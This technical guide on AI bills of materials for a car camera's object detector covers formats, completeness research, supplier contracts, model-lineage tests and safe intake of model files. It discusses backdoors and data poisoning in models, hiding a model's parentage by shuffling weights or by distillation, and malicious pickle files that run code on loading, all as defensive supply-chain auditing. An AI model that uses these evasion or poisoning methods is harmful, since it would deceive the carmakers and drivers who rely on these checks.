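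All of this guidance is voluntary. It is also likely to change as AI develops, according to the French agency ANSSI's announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). A supplier contract should therefore name the required elements instead of referring to "the G7 minimum".

### CycloneDX and SPDX

CISA names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, and advises organisations to accept either. CycloneDX began in 2017 at OWASP, a community of software-security specialists. Ecma International published version 1.7 as a formal standard, the *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). SPDX is a Linux Foundation project. Its version 3.0.1 covers AI models and datasets as well as software (SPDX, 2024).

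| What to record | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A component of type `machine-learning-model`, with a model card | An `AIPackage` |
| A dataset | A component of type `data`, or a short entry in the model card | A dataset package, which can state whether access is public or restricted |
| "Derived from" | The parent's entry under `pedigree`, in the list of `ancestors` | A `descendantOf` link from the new model to its parent |
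| "Trained on" | A reference in the model card's `datasets` | A `trainedOn` link |
| How somebody made it | A `formulation` with workflows, tasks, inputs and outputs | A `Build` with `hasInput` and `hasOutput` links, plus `usesTool` |

A CycloneDX file is mostly a nested list, in which the model's entry contains its model card and its ancestors. SPDX keeps the entries separate and joins them with named links. SPDX's *RelationshipType* gives the rule that a link should read as a sentence in the direction it points. For example, the trained detector is a `descendantOf` the pretrained model and was `trainedOn` the road images. The choice of format makes little difference for one camera model, but a supplier that derives dozens of detectors from a few parents may find SPDX easier to search.

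SPDX suggests using `hasDataFile` to link an AI model file to the software that uses it, but adds that this link "does not imply dependency". If the supplier links the detector to the camera software this way, it should also add a `dependsOn` link. Otherwise a search for everything the camera depends on may miss the detector.

Two suppliers can enter the same kind of file differently in CycloneDX. Its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, gives a single quantized file the type `machine-learning-model` in one example. In another, it treats the whole repository as the model and gives the weight files inside it the type `data`. A carmaker that searches for only one of these types will miss some weights.

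Many of the guide's examples are simplified, so engineers should check them before copying them. One example has a `composition` field where the format uses `compositions`. Another gives the manufacturer as plain text, although the CycloneDX 1.7 reference specifies an object with its own fields. Suppliers can catch such errors with a free validator before sending the file.

The guide's entry for Qwen-7B, a language model, lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face as the supplier. If the record named only the supplier, it would show an American company for a Chinese model, and the carmaker might sign a false declaration under the connected-vehicle rule. CycloneDX records the version as a commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the files on the hub.

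A bill of materials can conform to its format and still contain little information. The conformance rules in SPDX's AI profile require each AI package to have one declared licence and one concluded licence (the one the list's author believes applies). They do not cover hashes, parent models or training data.

Both formats are also changing. In January 2026, SPDX released a test candidate for version 3.1 and warned that some features might change or disappear before the final release. SPDX 3.0 has reached the draft stage as an international standard (ISO, 2026). CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December, and said that existing SBOMs would continue to work. Because cars stay on the road for many years, a contract should name the version as well as the format, and the carmaker should keep software that can read it.

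### When to write the list and when to replace it

Each list should state the stage at which its author generated it. CISA's categories are before, during and after the build, where "build" means compiling code or otherwise making it executable. CycloneDX has finer phases, from design to decommissioning, and one list can name several. A model goes through something like a build twice, once when training produces the weights and again when the compiler produces the deployed model.

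Each stage produces information that is hard to recover later. Before training, the supplier knows which parent model and images it plans to use. During training, its tools can record the versions of the data and libraries they load, which may differ from the plan. The deployed model's hash can be computed only after the compiler has finished. A tool that analyses the finished camera software may recognise a known library, but it cannot recover the list of training images from the weights. It therefore makes sense to have the training and compiling tools write their own records, and to assemble the release list from them after the build.

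CISA asks for a new SBOM with every new build or release. For a model, the trained version and the deployed version can change separately:

| Change | Trained model | Deployed model | What to do with the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new images | New | New | New lists for both models and for the camera release |
| New calibration set | Same | New | New lists for the deployed model and the release |
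| New compiler version | Same | New | New lists for the deployed model and the release |
| New runtime library | Same | Usually the same | New list for the release |
| Supplier discovers a missing fact | Same | Same | Correct the existing list and raise its version |

A new calibration set justifies a new bill of materials, with the set's own version and hash, because it can change what the deployed model computes. Suppose that a simple quantization tool finds the largest value that a layer produces on the calibration images and fits the 8-bit range to it. If that value is 6.35, the scale is 6.35 / 127 = 0.05. The supplier then adds night images with oncoming headlights, and the largest value rises to 12.7. The scale becomes 0.1, so the layer now rounds its values in steps twice as large. The trained weights are identical, but the deployed detector computes different numbers and might miss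 a faint pedestrian that it found before.

If the publisher of the pretrained model names its training data a year later, the supplier should issue a revised list, even though the detector has not changed. CycloneDX numbers lists so that the carmaker can tell a revision from a new release of the detector. A revised list keeps its serial number and goes from version 1 to version 2, whereas the list for a new release gets a new serial number and starts at version 1.

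CISA allows one list to link to others instead of repeating their entries, provided that the recipient can open all the lists. After a change of compiler, for example, the supplier's new list for the deployed model can link to the existing list for the trained model.

### A record for the camera's detector

The record below covers one release of the camera detector. All its names and values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

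| Component | Version | Producer | SHA-256 | Origin and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Commit 9f3c1e7 | Publisher on the model hub | a41f… | Original training data: UNKNOWN |
| Fine-tuning data | 7 | Tier-1 supplier | 03d8… | Images from the supplier's cameras and the carmaker's test fleet; labelling contractor: WITHHELD |
| Trained model | 4.2 | Tier-1 supplier | c66b… | Derived from the pretrained model; trained on fine-tuning data 7 |
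| Deployed model | 4.2, build 7 | Tier-1 supplier | 7be2… | Derived from trained model 4.2 with calibration set 3 and compiler 8.1 |
| Runtime library | 3.4.1 | Chipmaker | 51aa… | Loads and runs the deployed model |

The deployed model's hash is a known field. The supplier computed it, and the carmaker can check the received file against it. A match does not show that the file came from trained model 4.2, because the entry's record of the file's origin is only the supplier's statement.

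The list gives the original training data as "unknown" because the supplier, which wrote the list, does not know which images the publisher used and has no way of finding out. The carmaker will therefore gain nothing by asking the supplier again. It can ask the publisher, which presumably knows, test the model more thoroughly or insist on a different parent model.

The supplier knows who labelled its road images but is withholding the name, perhaps to keep a competitor from hiring the same contractor. The carmaker can negotiate for the name. It has good reason to insist if it plans to sell the car in the United States with a Level 3 system, because a labelling company in China might count as having helped to develop the software.

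Ecma International's *Overview* describes CycloneDX's completeness labels, which apply to groups of components or dependencies and include "complete", "incomplete" and "unknown". CycloneDX's *Component Assembly Compositions* shows a file that marks one library's contents as complete and another's as unknown. None of the labels in the overview means "withheld", so the supplier and the carmaker have to agree on a property or note for it that both understand.

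A better solution than omitting sensitive details may be to move them into a separate file. In CycloneDX, a manufacturing bill of materials, which describes how a component was made or a model was trained, can have its own access controls. The supplier could send the ordinary list to every engineer on the project and put the contractor's name in the manufacturing list, which only the carmaker's compliance staff could open.

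The hash for the fine-tuning data needs some explanation, because the dataset is a large collection of image files and labels. The supplier can compute a hash *h*ᵢ for each of the *n* files, write the hashes and file names into a manifest in a fixed order, and then hash the manifest:

*h*(dataset) = *H*(name₁, *h*₁, name₂, *h*₂, …, nameₙ, *h*ₙ)

Changing, adding or removing one image changes the dataset's hash. If the supplier later deletes a pedestrian's image for privacy reasons, the remaining files form a new version of the dataset. The supplier should keep the old manifest as a record of what it used to train version 4.2. A matching hash doesn't show that the labels are correct or that nobody poisoned the images before the supplier computed it.

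### ECU part numbers and hardware lists

To act on the record, the carmaker has to trace a component to particular cars. Its production and repair systems usually identify an ECU by part numbers, often one for the hardware and another for the software. Neither CISA's 17 fields nor the G7's 50 elements include a dedicated field for an ECU part number, but CISA's field for component identifiers can hold an organisation's own numbers. CycloneDX recommends that companies register a prefix for such identifiers so that two suppliers don't use the same property name for different things.

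In CycloneDX, the entry for the deployed model might look like this, again with invented values and a shortened hash:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "front-detector-deployed",
  "version": "4.2-build7",
  "hashes": [
    { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7be2..." }
  ],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "front-detector-trained",
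        "version": "4.2"
      }
    ]
  },
  "properties": [
    { "name": "examplesupplier:ecu:hardware-part", "value": "CAM-2210-B" },
    { "name": "examplesupplier:ecu:software-part", "value": "SW-88410-07" }
  ]
}
```

The hardware number would matter if the supplier had to switch to a different accelerator mid-production and recompile the detector. The two deployed models would have different hashes and part numbers but the same trained model as their parent. A flaw in the trained model would affect every car, while a flaw in one compiler would affect only the cars with the chip it compiles for.

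The G7 guidance covers hardware through a link to a separate hardware bill of materials, if one exists. CycloneDX can also list hardware directly, as a component of type `device`. If a device contains firmware, CycloneDX recommends separate entries for the physical part and the firmware. For the camera unit, the hardware list should include at least the image sensor, the accelerator and the main processor. It should also show which chip runs the detector, because how the US rule applies may depend on that.

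The SPDX 3.1 release candidate comes closer to what carmakers need. The SPDX project lists faster and more accurate hardware recalls as one use of its new hardware profile. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) also presents a safety profile for documentation under standards such as ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The slides include a demonstration graph based on Honda's supply chain, which illustrates how the links could work but is not evidence that a carmaker uses the format for its AI models. A supplier can try these features now but should be cautious about building a long production programme on a release candidate.

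Even a complete list describes a release of the camera software, not an individual car. After an over-the-air update, some cars will have the new detector while others, perhaps parked without reception, still run the old one. The carmaker therefore needs a second record that links each vehicle identification number to the part numbers and software version last confirmed in that car. It also has to keep each old bill of materials as long as any car may still run that release.

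## Find and check what the supplier's records leave out

Few publishers of pretrained models provide enough information to fill in a record like the camera's. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured the shortfall on Hugging Face in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. From entries for 2,942,466 public models, they selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and used a free OWASP tool to generate an AIBOM for each in CycloneDX format. Every file had all the fields that CycloneDX requires, but the average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100.

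### What the completeness score measures

The tool sorts the fields into five categories. Each category earns its weight multiplied by the share of its fields that contain something:

score = *P* × Σ (fields present / fields in category) × weight

*P* is a penalty factor. It takes off 10% if two or three critical fields are missing or 20% if four or more are, and a further 5% if at least five important fields are missing.

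| Category | Weight | Average share filled |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata about the AIBOM and the model's purpose | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts such as name, version and licence | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% |
| Links to code, papers and downloads | 10 | 68.02% |

These averages add up to 57 points, and the penalties account for the rest of the difference. No file scored below 46.6, partly because some of the points don't depend on the publisher. The required fields hold the format's name and version and the list's serial number and version, which the tool can fill in without any information about the model.

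The model card is the publisher's description of the model and contains most of what a carmaker wants to know. About 39% of the files named a dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% discussed safety risks. Nearly all had text in the description field, but Erfan and colleagues found a meaningful description in only 211. The others held placeholder text, so software that only checks whether the field is empty would accept almost all the files.

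The score also depends partly on the tool. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and information about training, are empty in all 97,940 files. Some publishers very likely stated what their models were for, so the tool probably misses that information or puts it somewhere else. The model-card fields also include vocabulary size and tokenizer type, which don't apply to an object detector. A low score is therefore a reason to read the publisher's page, but isn't enough on its own to reject the model.

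About 84% of the models in the sample generate text. The 1,082 image classifiers are more similar to a vehicle camera's detector. Publishers named a dataset for 914 of these classifiers (84%), compared with 38% of the text generators, but discussed safety risks for only 43. A supplier that starts from an image model has a fair chance of learning which dataset the publisher used, though the dataset's name does not identify the exact images or show whether anyone changed them.

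### What gets lost between suppliers

A tier-1 supplier knows far more about its detector than a hub page shows, but it has reasons to withhold some of it. A full list can reveal design choices to competitors. It can also document that the supplier shipped a component with a known flaw. *SBOMs in the Automotive Industry* (Hart, 2023) describes how a working group of carmakers and suppliers at Auto-ISAC, the car industry's organisation for sharing information about cyber threats, raised both concerns with US officials in 2019. The group asked how companies could protect intellectual property in a transparent list and how to balance transparency against liability. Ten carmakers and 20 suppliers later practised creating, sending and analysing SBOMs, and found the tools better than expected but still uneven.

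Fifty-four carmakers and suppliers worked on the SBOM report that Auto-ISAC published in February 2025 (Auto-ISAC, 2025). According to a summary by the security vendor Cybellum, *Understanding the 2025 Auto-ISAC Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Informational Report*, the report recommends writing SBOMs into supplier contracts and confidentiality agreements, and exchanging them securely. Auto-ISAC cannot impose these recommendations, as Hart noted, so what a supplier discloses depends on what its customer negotiates.

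Lists also lose detail as they move up the supply chain. Catena-X, a data-sharing network for the car industry, lets companies share data only with their direct suppliers and customers, a rule it adopted because of competition law. Each company therefore merges its suppliers' lists into its own before passing them on. Catena-X's *CX-0158 Car SBOM v.1.0.0* allows four ways to merge the lists. The table applies them to the camera's compression library, which is inside an image decoder that is itself inside the chipmaker's runtime library.

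| Option | What the tier-1 supplier does | What the carmaker learns about the compression library |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the chipmaker's list whole, under an anonymous entry | That the decoder uses it, and that both came from the same unnamed source |
| 2 (default) | Keeps the list whole but drops the anonymous entry | That the decoder uses it |
| 3 | Flattens the chipmaker's list and keeps the structure of its own | Only that it is somewhere in the camera |
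| 4 | Flattens everything | The same, and the supplier's own software loses its structure too |

Under option 1, the anonymous entry's identifier contains a hash of the chipmaker's list. If two suppliers use the same runtime library with the same list, the carmaker can see the match without learning the chipmaker's name. Option 4 protects trade secrets best, but Catena-X discourages it for most purposes because it may remove so much information that the list loses its value. If somebody reports a flaw in the compression library, a carmaker with a flat list knows that the camera is affected but not which component needs the fix.

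The standard causes a bigger problem for AI models because it requires SPDX 3.0 but permits only one kind of link, "depends on". A conforming file therefore cannot include the `descendantOf` and `trainedOn` links, which would connect the camera's detector to its parent model and its training images. The carmaker has to ask for them separately, for instance in a confidential annex to the contract.

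With ordinary software, the customer can check some of this. NTIA, the US agency that led the government's early SBOM work, suggests in its *DRAFT PLAYBOOK for Software Consumers* that a customer who receives source code compile it and compare the resulting SBOM with the supplier's. According to Black Duck (2025), a company that sells binary analysis, a customer who receives only a binary can either trust the supplier's list or analyse the binary. Neither check works well for a detector. Training is not deterministic, so retraining on the same images would usually produce different weights and a different hash. Binary analysis may find the decoder but can't identify the company that labelled the images.

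### Contract terms for models

The NTIA draft says that a customer may require a contractor to supply build-time data and identify proprietary third-party components. For an AI model, the carmaker can similarly set contract terms that let somebody check the facts without making them public.

Escrow is useful for material the carmaker may need only in an emergency. The supplier deposits the uncompressed model, the training code and settings, the dataset manifest and any withheld names with a neutral agent. The contract lists the events that release them, such as the supplier's insolvency, a recall or the discovery of a backdoor in the parent model. The carmaker should receive the hashes at deposit so it can later tell whether the deposit belongs to the release in its cars. Somebody should also try loading the model from the deposited files, because otherwise a missing file may go unnoticed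 until the supplier is no longer there to provide it.

An independent reviewer can answer questions that the supplier won't answer directly. Under a confidentiality agreement, the reviewer reads the training records and tells the carmaker, for example, whether any company in China labelled data for the detector, trained it or tested it, without naming the contractor. The reviewer could also keep the documentation for the US connected-vehicle rule on the carmaker's behalf.

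**The contract should also require notice before retraining.** A supplier may see a retrained detector as a routine improvement and deliver it under the same part number. The carmaker needs advance notice of any change to the parent model, training data, calibration set or compiler, with enough time for the assessment that Regulation 156 requires. The notice should give the old and new hashes and both versions' results on a fixed set of test images that the carmaker chose.

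None of these terms binds the publisher on the model hub, so for that part of the model's history the carmaker has to rely on public information or examine the model.

### Test where a model came from

The camera's record lists commit 9f3c1e7 as the detector's parent. If the supplier actually started from a different model, perhaps one with a known backdoor or a Chinese developer, the weights may show it, because fine-tuning leaves many traces of the parent. Training usually starts from random weights, and two models with separate random starts end up with largely unrelated weights even if they learned from the same images.

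*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. A neural network's internal units can change places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. The researchers shuffle the units of one model many times and count how many shuffled copies resemble the second model at least as closely as the original does. If the two models are independent, the original order should match the second model no better than a random order would. If none of 999 shuffled copies comes as close, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 1,000. The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 language models, even though developers had fine-tuned one of the models on a further 750 billion tokens, or pieces of text.

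Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units after fine-tuning, which defeats this version of the test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that first matches the units of the two models. It resists shuffling and works across different architectures, but it no longer gives exact probabilities.

The evidence closest to a camera comes from Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, who tested image classifiers. They take the parent's weights θ_P, the suspected child's weights θ_C and the weights θ₀ from which the parent's training began, and construct a third network:

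θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

This third network represents what fine-tuning changed. The researchers then give all three networks typical images of each class and images that the parent does not clearly assign to one class. If the child descends from the parent, its outputs combined with the third network's should match the parent's. A small trained network scores how closely they match.

The method detected 98–100% of true descendants and misidentified 0–3% of unrelated models as descendants, even when the researchers removed 10% of the weights before fine-tuning. However, the researchers had trained these classifiers themselves on fairly small collections of images, such as flowers and dog breeds. The method also needs the parent's starting weights and images from its training data. The publisher of the camera's pretrained model has disclosed no training data, so a tester would have to find substitute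 images and measure the error rates again.

Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one's outputs, is harder to detect. In tests by Shang and colleagues, detection fell to 76% for the most accurate imitation and 36% for the least accurate. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent by definition, because it starts from its own random weights. A supplier could therefore pass their test without cheating, even if its detector was trained entirely on the outputs of the model the supplier was supposed to avoid.

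#### When only the outputs are available

A carmaker that cannot see the weights can compare behaviour. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same *T* random prompts and compute the share on which both predict the same next token:

μ = (number of identical predictions) / *T*

Unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so the researchers compare the suspect with unrelated control models too. Suppose the suspect agrees with the claimed parent on 430 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 310. A statistical test shows whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. In a test on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs the method identified as related were related, and it found 80–90% of all related pairs.

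In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reran the method on newer models. It missed 14 of 160 true descendants and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of a relationship, but a negative result is weaker evidence against one, since the method missed about 9% of real descendants even though nobody had tried to hide them. Nikolić and colleagues did not test models that developers had deliberately disguised.

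These figures apply to language models. For a detector, the tester could compare the boxes that two models draw on the same images, but would first have to measure how often unrelated detectors agree. A clear daytime picture of a car would reveal little, because every competent detector finds the car. Nikolić and colleagues avoid prompts with an obvious continuation for the same reason.

#### Which model came first

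Knowing that two models are related doesn't show which one came from the other. This matters if the camera's detector turns out to be related to a Chinese laboratory's model, because the laboratory may have started from the German supplier's published work or the other way round. Li and colleagues use a third model from the same family to work out which model is the parent. The changes from a parent to two fine-tuned children usually point in unrelated directions, but the changes from one child to the parent and to the other child point in similar directions because both start by undoing the first child's fine-tuning.

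The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two routes, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Let ρ be the cosine seen from the parent, and let λ be the size of one child's change divided by the size of the other's. Seen from the first child, the cosine is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

If the changes are unrelated and equally large (ρ = 0, λ = 1), the parent's cosine is 0 and the child's is about 0.71, so the model with the lower value is the parent. The rule fails if ρ is more than half of λ. For example, with ρ = 0.15 and λ = 0.2, the child's value is 0.05, and the rule picks the wrong model. This can happen when one child has barely changed from its parent.

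The test got the direction right in 95.3% of cases on 176 language models. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from the family relationships declared on Hugging Face, some of which may be wrong. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool for auditing those declarations and avoids relying on them by testing it on 15 models whose parentage the publishers' own documents confirm. Its developers intend the tool to give no verdict on quantized copies, so it would not help a carmaker that has only the 25 MB deployed model. The contract should therefore give an independent tester access to the trained weights.

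Even a correct result confirms only which model family the detector belongs to. The detector may descend from the model named in the record and still have inherited a backdoor from it.

### Signed claims about training

A supplier can record and sign a model's history during training instead of reconstructing it afterwards. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AIBOM with separately signed entries for the datasets, the training code, the settings, the weights and the software that runs the model. Hashes link each entry to the ones it builds on. For the camera, the entry for trained model 4.2 would lead back to the hash of fine-tuning data 7, and swapping the dataset later would break the link. TAIBOM's main addition is the signatures, because SPDX 3.0.1 can link a model to its training data with `trainedOn`, although the paper criticises SPDX for lacking such links.

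A supplier could still sign a false entry. Three other systems, which Erfan and colleagues describe briefly, produce the evidence closer to the training itself:

| System | What it binds together | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | Datasets, model details and training environment | Hashes and signed attestations that it makes during training |
| Atlas | The steps in a model's life | Trusted execution environments and transparency logs |
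| Laminator | A model and stated properties of it | Attestation by the hardware |

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. A transparency log is a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Either makes it harder for a supplier to invent a training history afterwards, but the supplier may have to train on particular hardware and maintain more keys and records.

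Hashing the data also takes time. At the speed that Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for their largest model, a server like theirs would need about half an hour to hash two terabytes of road images. It would need about ten days for a petabyte, which a large test fleet could collect, though several servers could share the work. Safronov and colleagues suggest signing only a sample of very large datasets, which saves time but can miss small changes. If the signature covers a random 1% of the images and an attacker alters 100 images, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

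Signing every image would not solve the problem of poisoned data either. An employee of the labelling contractor could remove the boxes around cyclists in a few thousand night images before the supplier computes the dataset's hash. The supplier would then train on those images and sign a record of having done so. If somebody discovered the sabotage a year later, the record would still be true, because version 4.2 did learn from dataset 7 and the hashes would still match. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave for future work how to withdraw trust from every entry built on a bad dataset. Until then, the carmaker can at least follow the links from dataset 7 to find the affected models.

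### Decide what to do about a missing field

A gap matters if a plausible answer would change the carmaker's decision. The carmaker can apply the following rule to each missing field before release:

- **Accept** the gap if no plausible answer would change the decision, and record the reason.
- **Test further** if an answer could change the decision and somebody can either find it out or test for the danger behind it.
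- **Reject** the model, or the use that makes the field important, if neither is possible or the supplier refuses to cooperate.

The number of empty fields is a poor guide, since one missing hash can matter more than ten missing descriptions. For the camera, the rule might give these results:

| Missing field | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used in training | Accept | No answer would affect the detector's safety or make its sale unlawful |
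| Hash of the deployed model | Reject the delivery until the supplier adds it | The supplier can compute it in moments, and the carmaker needs it to identify the file |
| Original training data, unknown to the supplier | Test further | Asking the supplier again won't help, but behavioural tests may reveal some of the dangers |
| Parent model | Test further; reject for a US Level 3 car if the answer stays unclear | Lineage tests can check suspected parents, but an officer has to certify the software's origin |
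| Labelling contractor, withheld | Accept for a Level 2 car after checking a sample of the labels; for a US Level 3 car, require an independent review or reject | The name says little about the quality of the labels but may decide whether the sale is lawful |

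## Vet model files and software libraries before use

In some formats, the pretrained detector's file can run a stranger's code as soon as it is opened, even if the record of its origin is complete. A supplier can put models and software libraries through one intake procedure before any engineer loads them on a machine that holds something valuable. Most measurements of how well such checks work come from public model hubs rather than vehicle programmes, though some of the test files were object detectors like the camera's.

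### The intake procedure

Suppose the pretrained detector is a PyTorch file. The tier-1 supplier takes it in as follows:

1. Pin an exact version. The engineer requests commit 9f3c1e7 by its full identifier, because a branch name such as "main" points to whatever the publisher uploaded last.
2. Download into quarantine. A separate machine fetches the files. It holds no training data, signing keys or passwords, and nobody opens the model there.
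3. Check the hash and the publisher. The supplier computes the file's hash, verifies a signature if the publisher provides one, and follows a link from the publisher's own website to the hub account to rule out an impostor.
4. Inspect the format. The supplier looks at the contents of every file in the repository, including scripts and configuration files, and does not rely on the file extensions.
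5. Scan the files with at least one scanner that supports the format.
6. Convert the weights to a format that holds only data.
7. Load the converted model in isolation, on a disposable virtual machine without network access, and log which files it touches and which connections it attempts.
8. Approve the model into an internal registry. Someone other than the requesting engineer reviews the results. The registry stores the converted file with both hashes, the commit, the licence, the date and the scan reports, and the training machines can download models only from there.

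Step 6 is the riskiest step for many PyTorch files, because the converter usually has to load the original file first. The supplier should therefore run the converter on a disposable machine too, and delete the machine afterwards. Hostile code that runs during the conversion could change the weights before the converter writes them to the new file. The new file would still be safe to open, but it might not contain the publisher's model.

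A run in step 7 with no suspicious behavior is weak evidence of safety, because malicious code can stay inactive until it reaches a more valuable target. The isolation is useful mainly because it limits the damage.

The supplier vets libraries the same way as model files, except that it skips the conversion step and checks each library and version against public databases of known vulnerabilities. It can pin the libraries in a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages depend on.

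### Why opening a model can run code

Python's standard module for saving objects is pickle, and PyTorch uses it for its usual model files. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python runs to rebuild the object. Most create ordinary values such as numbers and lists, but others import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Model libraries need these calls to rebuild their own kinds of objects, such as the layers of a detector. An attacker can use the same calls to start another program while the file is still loading.

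People have warned about pickle files since at least 2011, but the format remains common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files, and 21% offered the model in no other format. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Many of these repositories also offer the model in a safer format, so a supplier should look for that version before converting a pickle file.

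### What the safer formats and loading modes prevent

The Safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, contains no instructions for the loading software to execute. The file starts with a short description of each array of weights (its name, number type, dimensions and position), and the rest is raw numbers. The loading software could still contain a bug, although independent security audits support the format's reputation as safe.

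A safetensors file does not contain the code that defines the detector's layers and how they connect. The supplier has to get that code separately, and if it comes from the same unknown publisher, it could also be malicious. The format also does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, stores a model's layers as well as its weights. It describes the model as a graph of operations from a fixed list, such as convolution and addition. An ONNX file can't call an arbitrary Python function, but a model may need custom operations from an external library, which contains executable code. A model can also keep its weights in separate files, which it refers to by path. Versions of the ONNX package before 1.13 could follow a path to a file outside the model's folder. The public identifier for this vulnerability is CVE-2022-25882.

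PyTorch's weights-only mode still reads pickle files, but it permits only a short list of functions and data types. It has been the default since version 2.6. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a crafted file could run code even in this mode (CVE-2025-32434). A model library can also turn this restriction off. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a library for text models, does so because its own models would not load otherwise. An engineer who relies on the default should check which setting the library passes to PyTorch.

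#### Six flaws in formats advertised as secure

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether a loader can restore a complete model securely. They reviewed the documented ways of sharing models in five popular frameworks and on five hubs. Then they examined the source code of two loaders that promise security: the "safe mode" of the Keras framework, and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models.

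Researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in Keras and three in Skops, that let a crafted model run code when somebody loaded it. Both libraries describe the model in JSON, a text format for data. The loader turns that text into Python objects and function calls, so security depends on how strictly it checks the text first, even though JSON looks much safer than pickle. In two of the Skops flaws, the loader validated one part of the description and then acted on another. In one of the Keras flaws, safe mode had no effect on files in an older format, and Keras gave no warning.

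The maintainers fixed all six, the last of them in Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0. Google's security team also told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, and that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". A supplier may find this response more useful than the fixes.

The name of the setting still affects how people judge the risk. Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models. With safe mode off, respondents rated their comfort at 4.5 out of 10 on average, and 44 worried that the model could run code. With it on, the average rose to 7.8 and eight worried. The sample was small and the researchers recruited partly through social media, but a supplier should probably write its intake rules assuming that some of its engineers also worry less when safe mode is on.

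| Format or mode | What loading the file can do | What the supplier still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle without restrictions | Call any Python function | Everything; load it only in isolation |
| PyTorch weights-only | Call functions from a short list | PyTorch version; code for the layers |
| Keras safe mode | Rebuild layers from a description, with restrictions | Keras version; any custom layers |
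| TensorFlow SavedModel | Run a graph whose operations may reach files or the network | The operations in the graph; load it only in isolation |
| ONNX | Build a graph from listed operations | Custom operations; references to other files |
| Safetensors | Read numbers | Code for the layers |

### How well scanners and restricted loaders work

A scanner checks a file and flags it if it finds something suspicious, usually a function on a list of forbidden ones. A restricted loader opens the file but blocks any function that isn't on a list of permitted ones. Scanners are the most widely deployed protection for pickle models, according to *PickleFuzzer*.

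Kellas and colleagues compared both approaches on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing. They also built their own restricted loader, PickleBall. It analyses the source code of the library that made the model, identifies which classes and functions a genuine model from that library needs, and permits only those. The analysis took less than 30 seconds per library, and enforcing the restrictions increased loading time by an average of 2.6%.

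| Tool | Approach | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner that reads the file | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that watches the file load | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | 0 of 252 (0%) |
| PyTorch weights-only | Restricted loader | 0 of 84 (0%) | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 of 84 (0%) | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

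ModelScan missed malicious models mostly because its list of forbidden functions was incomplete, and no such list can be complete. The restricted loaders missed none of the 84 malicious files, but a sample that small can't rule out a true miss rate of up to about 3.5%. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to cause harm, though they knew of no case where anyone had done so.

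Restricted loaders did worse than average on the kind of model a vehicle's camera might use. The test included 63 object detectors from the YOLO family, which is popular for finding cars and people in images. PyTorch's weights-only mode loaded none of them. PickleBall loaded 19 and blocked 44, mainly because the blocked files refer to the same piece of code under inconsistent names. Those 44 made up most of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall blocked. The 19 that loaded gave the same results on a standard image collection as they had without restrictions. A supplier that starts from a detector of this kind should expect the restricted loader to block it and should decide beforehand what to do then, because the danger is that an engineer will turn off the restriction to get on with the work.

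How much an alarm means depends on how rare malicious models are. Suppose that one candidate file in 1,000 is malicious and that ModelScan performs as it did in the test. The probability that a flagged file is really malicious is

(0.001 × 0.893) / (0.001 × 0.893 + 0.999 × 0.063) ≈ 1.4%

About 70 of every 71 alarms would be false, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms tend to stop reading them. A clean scan would reduce the chance that the file is malicious from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 9,000, but would not rule it out.

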